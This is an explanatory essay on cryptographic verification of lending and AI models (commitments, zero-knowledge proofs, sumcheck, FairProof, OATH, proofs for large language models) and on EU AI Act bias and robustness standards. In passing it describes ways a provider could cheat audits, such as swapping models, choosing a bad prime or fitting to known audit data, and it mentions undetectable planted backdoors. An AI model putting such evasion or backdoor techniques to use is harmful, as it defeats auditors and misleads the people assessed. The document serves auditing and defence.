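A lender could show an auditor one model, pass the audit, and then use another to refuse applicants. Publishing the model would prevent this, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. Two cryptographic tools let a lender prove which model it used while keeping the model secret. A commitment fixes the model at a particular moment. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a decision came from the committed model, or that this model has a stated property.

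### Committing to a model

To commit, the lender puts its model's weights W and a long random string ρ through a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the result:

com = H(W, ρ).

A commitment is hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about W, and binding, meaning that the lender can't feasibly find different weights that give the same com. Without the random string, a rival could uncover a simple model by trying every possible set of weights. For a scorecard with two whole-number weights between 0 and 100, the rival would only have to hash 10,201 combinations and see which one matches.

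The lender could show what it had committed to by revealing W and ρ, but that would give the model away. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The prover, here the lender, convinces a verifier, such as a customer or regulator, that it knows secret values that meet a public condition. For example, the condition might be that W and ρ produce the published com and that a model with weights W refuses an applicant with data x. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, list the three properties such a proof needs:

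- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing an honest verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, a program that doesn't know the secret could produce messages that the verifier can't tell apart from the real ones.

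### Turning a decision into equations

Take the scorecard from the counterfactual example, which gives an applicant with an income of £30,000 and four years of credit history 80 of the 100 points she needs. Its weights are now secret: w₁ = 2 for each £1,000 of income and w₂ = 5 for each year of history. To prove that the refusal was correct, the lender shows that it knows values that satisfy these constraints:

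- 30w₁ = u₁ and 4w₂ = u₂
- u₁ + u₂ = s
- 99 − s = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅ + 64b₆
- bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The last line forces each bᵢ to be 0 or 1, so 99 − s can't be negative and the score is at most 99. Here s = 80, so 99 − s = 19 = 16 + 2 + 1. Further constraints tie w₁ and w₂ to the commitment.

Proof systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p, and a badly chosen prime lets the lender cheat. Suppose p is 101 and an applicant scores 100. Then 99 − 100 = −1, which has remainder 100, and 100 = 64 + 32 + 4. The constraints hold, so the lender can falsely prove that it was right to refuse someone who passed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that every quantity stays within limits that rule out such errors.

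A large network needs billions of equations, far too many to check one by one. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), most systems for large models rely on the sumcheck protocol, which checks a huge sum with a few random questions. Suppose the lender claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The lender adds up the cases for y and sends the result as a function of x, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
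2. The verifier picks a random value, say x = 5. Since g(5) = 37, the lender must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37.
3. The lender sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks y = 3 and compares h(3) = 56 with f(5, 3), which the lender must supply from its commitment.

To claim a total of 12, the lender would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 2 + 8x. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value (here 42). The lender then has another false claim to defend, which the last step exposes. Each variable takes one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The lender's messages reveal something about f, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask them with random numbers.

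### FairProof and individual fairness

Yadav and colleagues' system gives each customer a certificate about their own decision. It concerns local individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get the same result. Let x* be the applicant's data, and let x̄ stand for x without sensitive features such as sex. The model f is ε-individually fair at x* if

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with ‖x̄ − x̄*‖₂ ≤ ε.

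Yadav and colleagues standardise the features, so an ε of 0.5 means that changing the applicant's sex and one other feature, the latter by up to half a standard deviation, would not alter the decision. This is close to a robustness certificate, and the method for finding ε comes from robustness research. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and is linear within each. The program starts in the applicant's region, measures the distance to every edge, crosses the nearest edge and repeats until the nearest remaining edge is one where the label changes. It does this for each value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest distance.

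The lender runs this search privately, then proves that the regions follow from the committed weights, that the distances are correct, and that each edge it crossed was the nearest one left. It measures the distance from the applicant x* to an edge as the distance to the line a·x = b containing that edge, which is |b − a·x*|/‖a‖. For the line 3x + 4y = 20 and an applicant at (2, 1), this is |20 − 10|/5 = 2. An edge that covers only part of its line may be farther away than this, so the certificate gives a lower bound on ε.

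The algorithm as printed doesn't compare the labels between values of the sensitive feature. If a model approves every man and refuses every woman, the label never changes among men or among women, so the program finds no limit on ε, although sex alone decides the outcome. The lender could fix this by also proving that the applicant would get the same label with each value of the feature, which would take one more run of the model per value.

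### OATH and group fairness

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a three-phase system for proving that a group measure, such as the gap in selection rates, is at most a threshold θ.

1. The lender commits to its model and a calibration data set, and proves to an auditor that the gap on those data is at most θ.
2. Each applicant signs a request, and the lender signs its decision. The applicant sends the auditor a hash of both, which reveals neither. This involves no zero-knowledge proof, so it is fast.
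3. Later, the lender proves that the gap over all recorded decisions is at most θ. The auditor picks ν decisions at random from each group, and the lender proves that each one came from the committed model and matches the applicant's hash.

The sample can be small because a lender must alter many records to change the gap. Altering a share p_a of one group's records and p_b of the other's moves the gap by at most p_a + p_b. To move it by ε, the lender must therefore alter at least ε/2 of the records in one of the groups, and

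P(lender escapes) ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Suppose the true gap is eight percentage points and the limit is five. The lender must hide three points, so it has to alter at least 1.5% of one group's records. A check of 300 decisions per group would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 per group, which limits the chance of hiding even one point to about five in a billion. (They once give this figure for 1,000 per group, where the formula gives 0.7%.)

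| | FairProof | OATH |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Networks with up to 130 parameters | Logistic regression, and a network with 130 parameters |
| Customer's wait per decision | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes | About 0.23 seconds |
| Other work | 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of preparation | 10 to 157 seconds to certify, 83 minutes to audit |
| What the customer gets | A proof of 43.5 KB for the fastest model, which takes seconds to check | A signed decision |

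OATH's times in the table are for logistic regression on a laptop. For a million decisions by the 130-parameter network, Franzese and colleagues put the total computing time at about ten years for FairProof and under three days for OATH. They only estimated the computing time for larger models. An image network with 42.5 million parameters would take about 115 days, compared with 17 years if the firm proved every decision separately. OATH's proofs are interactive, so they convince the auditor who took part but not someone who receives a record of the proof afterwards.

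The two systems also differ in what they assume and what they reveal. FairProof needs no reference data, but it assumes that the firm has published one commitment for everybody, and it leaks the number of edges the search crossed. OATH reveals how many applicants belong to each group. It assumes that applicants are real people who give true information and don't collude with the lender or the auditor. To enforce equalised odds, it would also need data on who would have repaid, which nobody observes for refused applicants.

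### Which data the proof refers to

A proof that a model is accurate or fair on a particular data set can be correct but misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm that knows the audit data in advance can pass the audit with a model that performs very differently on fresh data from the same source. The paper classes six of nine published schemes as at least partly vulnerable, but not FairProof or OATH.

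Their remedy requires the firm to commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample, and then to prove its result on that sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 cases and passes any model with a measured error of up to 7%. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of passing a model with a true error above 9% to 2e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²), or about 0.07%. Halving the allowance from two percentage points to one takes 40,000 cases for the same bound. The auditor still has to draw the cases from the population that the model will serve.

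*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does not use individual records. For the scorecard above, the gap between two groups' average scores depends only on the weights and the groups' average features. If the groups differ by £3,000 in average income and by one year in average credit history, the gap is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11 points. For a neural network, *FairZK* derives an upper bound on this gap from how much each layer can amplify a difference between its inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved the bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

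The group averages could come from census statistics, but a lender's applicants may not resemble the census population. The bound covers average scores, not decisions, and the same is true of the layer that Troxell and colleagues attach to a network.

### Proofs for large language models

Someone who pays for a large language model can't easily tell whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. A year ago, proving that the provider hadn't done so was very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of one) from a model with seven billion parameters. Specialised systems were already faster. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports that a proof for GPT-2, a small early model, takes about 22 seconds. Another system, zkLLM, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters.

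Solberg's system and FlashProve, which Anthropic presents in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), both date from November 2026 and go much further. The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues, and the FlashProve figures come from Solberg. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors were of different kinds.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
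|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |

With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At public prices, Solberg's proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents.

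A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the point where it stops and any random choices along the way, whereas a FlashProve proof checks one token by default. FlashProve has an option to check every token, but it applies a looser test. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

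Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between runs, but this changes the model. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. If a provider served the original but used the whole-number version for its proofs, the proofs would be about a different model from the one it served.

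Other researchers reduce the computation required by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers and reports one trial on a model with 70 billion parameters. If an auditor checked eight of 80 layers, cheating in just one layer would go undetected 90% of the time, so this approach works best against a provider that cheats often or in many layers.

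### Proofs of training

A firm may also want to prove how it made a model, for instance that it used the data it declared. This is much harder, because training repeats a larger calculation many times. Xia and colleagues studied a form of fine-tuning in which a developer adjusts a small add-on to an existing model. They report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps would take two to four weeks.

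Proofs are more practical for smaller models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites one system that proves a training step in under a second for a network with ten million parameters. It also warns that a proof of training doesn't hide the training method, because the verifier has to know it. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a type of model for data in tables, such as loan applications.

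*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a stated result on inputs the auditor chooses, without proving the training steps. Proving this took 131 seconds for a 512-token test of a 13-billion-parameter model. It takes less computation than proving the training steps because the length of the training run doesn't matter, but it doesn't show which data the developer used. Even a full proof of training shows only that the developer used a particular file, and the records in that file may be wrong.

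### Inputs and decisions outside the proof

A proof that the committed model refused x is useful to an applicant only if x describes her. In FairProof the customer supplies the data, but lenders take much of theirs from credit files. If somebody else's default is on her file, the lender can still prove that its model refused a person with a default. The credit agency could sign its records, and the lender could prove that it used the signed version, but the record could still be wrong.

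Some decisions may never reach the model. Staff might discourage someone from applying, or override an approval. OATH's auditor can check only the decisions for which applicants sent a hash, so every applicant needs software to send one. A lender could keep some people out of the audit by answering them by telephone.

The proof may also cover the wrong fairness property. OATH equalises selection rates by giving each group its own cutoff, which Corbett-Davies and Goel would call discrimination. FairProof treats two people as similar if they match on everything except the sensitive features, so a model that penalises the postcodes where most of one group live could still receive good certificates. Cryptography can show that a lender kept to the criterion it announced, but someone still has to choose between criteria, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

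### What access to the weights can show

Some auditors ask for a model's weights because queries alone give a limited view of it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a developer can plant behaviour in some kinds of model that no feasible inspection would find. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the weights therefore can't conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour. A commitment doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the model hasn't changed since the audit.

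Access to the weights still supports narrower claims. If a verifier proves that a network never gives a particular answer for any input in a stated range, as Reluplex did for ACAS Xu, the result holds for that range even if the developer planted a backdoor. An auditor with the weights can also check that they match the commitment and rerun any past decision.

### Signed logs and trusted hardware

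The rules in the earlier cases call for other kinds of evidence, such as audits, outside reviews and stated reasons. A firm could also offer a zero-knowledge proof, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept one in place of that evidence. Few firms could produce one today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered a product for zero-knowledge proofs, and rated the method as needing more research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes current systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure.

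Signed logs take much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. If applicant and lender both sign each request and decision, as in OATH's second phase, neither can change the record later. The log doesn't show which model made the decision, but a regulator with confidential access to the committed model could rerun a random sample of decisions. The chance of catching a cheat would be the same as in OATH, without zero-knowledge proofs. But the lender would have to trust the regulator with its model and its applicants' data.

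Trusted hardware keeps the model secret with little loss of speed. A processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran. Xia and colleagues point out that users then have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Alternatively, several providers can run the same model and resolve any disagreement step by step, which works if at least one of them is honest and the model gives identical results on every machine.

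Statistical checks are faster still. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals a few of them, along with the weights that connect them. For a model with seven billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof. The guarantee is weaker, and every check reveals a little of the model.

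For a lender that uses logistic regression, computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid zero-knowledge proofs, since OATH's audit took less than an hour and a half on a laptop. Organising the audit is harder, because every applicant has to send hashes to an auditor and someone has to choose θ.

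## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a system usually sets its own limits, such as θ. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two annexes. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and welfare. Annex I covers AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

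A hiring tool or a lender's credit model would therefore be high-risk. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and the Act's requirements apply to them only through vehicle and aviation rules, so a collision-avoidance system like ACAS Xu wouldn't be directly subject to the Act's articles on bias and robustness.

### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 requires the data sets used to train and test a system to be "sufficiently representative" and have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people it will be used on. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases.

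Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and their providers must guard against attacks, including adversarial examples.

Neither article names a metric or a threshold. The Act does expect numbers to exist, however. Article 15 obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 9, on risk management, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. An amendment in July 2026 left all these phrases alone. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act with the changes marked.)

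The Act doesn't require fairness as such. According to the abstract of a paper by Davis and Schwemer, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the word appears in the recitals, which explain the law, but lawmakers dropped the European Parliament's proposal for a fairness principle. Davis and Schwemer think any meaning the term acquires will probably come from technical standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

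Measuring bias by ethnicity or religion requires data that EU privacy law normally protects from such use. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added Article 4a, which lets providers process these data when doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. One condition bars other parties from accessing the data, which could make it harder to give the records to an outside auditor. A zero-knowledge proof like OATH's might avoid this problem.

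### Harmonised standards and self-assessment

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission requests from European standards bodies, here mainly CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standards, but they must then show by other means that they comply.

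The Commission cited the first standard for the Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that this standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work. Standards bodies are still developing the standards on bias and risk.

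Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Within that annex, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may currently need an assessment by an outside body. For products under Annex I, the existing product rules determine the procedure. Some of these rules let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. To avoid one for a product that contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If neither covered robustness, for example, the manufacturer would need an outside assessment.

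A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. This leaves more of a record than New York's law does.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

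Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new employers in 2028 and beyond without meeting Articles 10 and 15. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on new data counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a welfare model like Amsterdam's could run for years before the rules applied to it.

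### A draft standard on bias

The draft standard prEN 18283 is likely to determine what Article 10 means in practice. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the project, dates the draft to November 2026. The draft covers bias that comes from the design of the algorithm as well as bias in data. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. (A deployer is an organisation that uses it.)

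Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the draft requires of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerance for each metric before testing.
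4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing its real-world outcomes is only a recommendation.
5. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft acknowledges that a system can't do best on every bias metric at once. Napolitano's example shows how much depends on step 2. A hiring tool screens 100 candidates from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. It recommends 80% of the qualified candidates in each group and nobody unqualified, which gives 40 people from the first group and 16 from the second. The gap in true positive rates is zero, so the tool passes at any tolerance if the provider chose that metric, but the gap in selection rates is 24 percentage points. A provider could credibly justify either metric.

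Fixing the tolerance beforehand stops a provider from choosing one after testing to make the result look good. But the rule doesn't limit how large the tolerance can be, so a provider could set it at 20 points if it did so in advance, in writing and with some justification.

Because checking outcomes is only recommended, the mandatory tests also miss cases where a tool suggests equal shares of men and women but managers mostly interview the men.

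A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers data sets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. Article 10 requires these qualities but doesn't specify how to measure them.

### Who has to prove what

According to Napolitano, the draft's tests require the provider to show that a system is acceptable, rather than requiring others to show that it isn't. This makes a large difference to the statistics. Let d be the measured gap between two groups, SE its standard error and τ the tolerance.

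An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap. It finds bias only if |d| > 1.96 × SE, so a small sample favours the provider. The usual way to reverse the burden is an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap is at least τ. The system passes only if

|d| + 1.645 × SE < τ.

With this rule, a system whose true gap is τ or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing. Here are two hiring tools that each find about half of the qualified candidates, with a tolerance of five percentage points:

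| Qualified candidates per group | Measured gap | Standard error | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 points | 7.1 points | No bias found | Fails (0 + 11.6 is above 5) |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.7 points | Bias found | Passes (2 + 1.2 is below 5) |

The two tests give different results for both tools. The equivalence test's results are more sensible, because little is known about the first tool and the second tool's gap is small.

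It also needs a lot of data. Even if a tool has no true gap and finds half of the qualified candidates in each group, the provider needs about 1,700 qualified candidates from each group for an 80% chance of passing. With a tolerance of one point, it needs about 43,000. A small minority may not have that many qualified candidates. This gives the provider a reason to collect more data, but also to declare a looser tolerance.

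### Risk criteria without a risk level

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, also leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It does set out how to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in February 2026 that the drafters had finished the text the previous December and sent it to the Commission before the public consultation.

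An objective criterion is one that other people can check, but it needn't be strict. Suppose one provider of a hospital triage system accepts a dangerous error in one case in a thousand, and another accepts one in a million. Both criteria are objective, and the standard alone wouldn't rule out the first. In the certificate that Levy and Perl propose, a public authority would set the accepted error rate.

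### Formal and statistical tests of robustness

Two international documents cover robustness in more technical detail. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal methods such as those used on the ACAS Xu networks. Part 3 of the same series, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025)).

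Both parts require a description of the system's domain, meaning the inputs it is supposed to handle, and of the disturbances it should withstand. A formal assessment also needs an exact statement of how the network should respond. The draft describes several properties that an assessor might check:

- Stability: the output stays the same under a given disturbance, as in a robustness certificate for a photograph.
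- Sensitivity: the output changes by no more than a set amount.
- Reachability: a system that the network controls can, or can't, get into a given set of states.

A proof that aircraft following ACAS Xu's advice stay apart would be a reachability result. According to the draft, statistical tests of reachability can miss dangerous sequences of actions, and the probability of these sequences is hard to estimate.

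One statistical method compares performance in normal and abnormal conditions. In an example from the draft, developers build a speech recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of its users are men. Suppose it correctly recognises 96% of women's sentences and 88% of men's. Its accuracy is then 92% on the intended mix and 89.6% in use, a drop of 2.4 points. The system counts as robust if the drop is within a threshold, which the draft leaves the organisation to set beforehand, taking into account the task, the context and good practice. A system with a small drop can still perform poorly, since one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 59% would pass more easily than this one.

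Another method applies a disturbance, such as random typing errors, to many inputs and measures how often the system fails. The system counts as robust if this rate is below the threshold. The rule makes no allowance for sampling error, so a system can pass even if its true failure rate is above the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the tester runs 100 tests, a system with no failures passes, although by the rule of 3 its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. A system that fails 2% of the time would pass about 13% of the time. The bias draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, and requiring an upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below the threshold would do the same here.

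The draft calls statistical methods for estimating the probability of a failure "not sound", because they can miss failures that a proof would rule out, but these methods can explore inputs that are too varied for a proof. The draft also requires tests on regularly collected data once the system is in use, which could reveal distribution shift. It recommends checking whether a change of hardware or arithmetic affects the results.

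Neither part of ISO/IEC 24029 currently gives a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. That would take a harmonised standard for Article 15, and the Commission doesn't appear to have cited one yet. The Act encourages European drafters to borrow from international standards, but *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that the Commission has warned them against adopting ISO material that conflicts with the Act's aims. For now, a provider could include an ISO/IEC 24029 assessment in its technical documentation, and an authority would decide how much weight to give it.

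### Matching the tools to the duties

None of the formal tools amounts to compliance with an article, but each could supply evidence for part of one:

| Tool | Duty it bears on | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, with a confidence interval | Examining bias (Article 10) | The gap is within the declared tolerance for people like those tested | That the metric and tolerance are right, or that the labels are correct |
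| Training under a fairness constraint | Mitigating bias (Article 10) | The provider limited a stated gap, and roughly what this cost in accuracy | That the gap stays small when applicants change |
| Randomised smoothing | Robustness and adversarial examples (Article 15) | No change within a small radius alters the label of a given photograph, with a small chance of error | Anything about fog, rain or photographs nobody certified |
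| Formal verification | Robustness (Article 15) | A property holds for every input in a stated range | That the property is enough for safety |
| Upper bound from clean tests | Testing against thresholds (Article 9), accuracy (Article 15) | The failure rate in the sampled conditions is probably below a limit | How the system copes with attackers or new conditions |
| Counterfactuals and Shapley values | The right to an explanation | What would have changed a decision, or how a score differs from a baseline | That the decision was fair |
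| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Documentation and records | The model in use is the one the provider assessed | That the assessment asked the right questions |

The tools for Article 15 are hardest to apply to the most widely used systems. A verifier can prove properties of a small credit model, but not of a large language model that screens CVs. The CV screener's provider would have to rely mostly on statistical tests, and the draft standards let the provider set the pass mark.

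### Who should choose the numbers

Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act hands difficult questions of value to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions alone, but they may never finish if they wait for companies, unions and campaigners to agree. Davis and Schmidt feared that the standards would be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Levy and Perl likewise find the Act's terms on robustness too vague. So far, the draft standard on bias is fairly strict about procedure but does not specify numbers.

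There is a good case for letting the choice of fairness metric depend on the context. Davis and Schmidt accept that general wording keeps the law from going out of date and standards bodies can react faster than lawmakers. Writing one metric into law would also be a mistake, because some metrics reduce accuracy much more than others and the right one depends on what happens to the people who are flagged.

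But this mainly supports flexible metrics. It is a weaker reason to let providers set their own tolerances, because a strict tolerance costs the provider money, while a loose one mostly harms the people the system assesses. An authority could set tolerances for each use. Meta's settlement did something like this for one company's housing ads, with numerical limits and a reviewer. However, people may treat an official number as a pass mark whatever the sample size, as with the four-fifths rule.

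One compromise, which the bias draft adopts, is to let providers choose their numbers but make them declare and justify them. Napolitano objects that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, so the people affected cannot contest it. A rejected applicant has no right to know which fairness metric the provider chose, what biases it found or how large a gap it considered acceptable.

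The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook ads for preschool teachers in France went to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics only 6%, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. If half of the eligible audience were women, the variance under the formula in Meta's US settlement would be 43% for the teaching ads and 44% for the mechanic ads, far above the settlement's 10% limit. In 2025, a Dutch human rights body and the French equality regulator both found Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminatory, though they might never have examined it without the campaigners' investigation. Meta rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms simply show each ad to the people most interested in it.

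Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, national bodies that enforce equality law can get a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. That could include the bias profile. Publishing the profiles would go further, but New York's experience suggests that someone would also need to check them, since many of the audits published there contained impossible ratios or lacked data.

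The public also sees little of how the standards are developed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the European Commission to make the process more open. Her inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which the Commission describes in its reply as a civil society organisation concerned with how transparent and inclusive the process is.

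The European Ombudsman found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless stressed that the process should be transparent, because these standards will be key to how the law works. Her request concerns the people who write the standards, so even if the Commission fully acts on it, providers won't have to publish the tolerances they choose.
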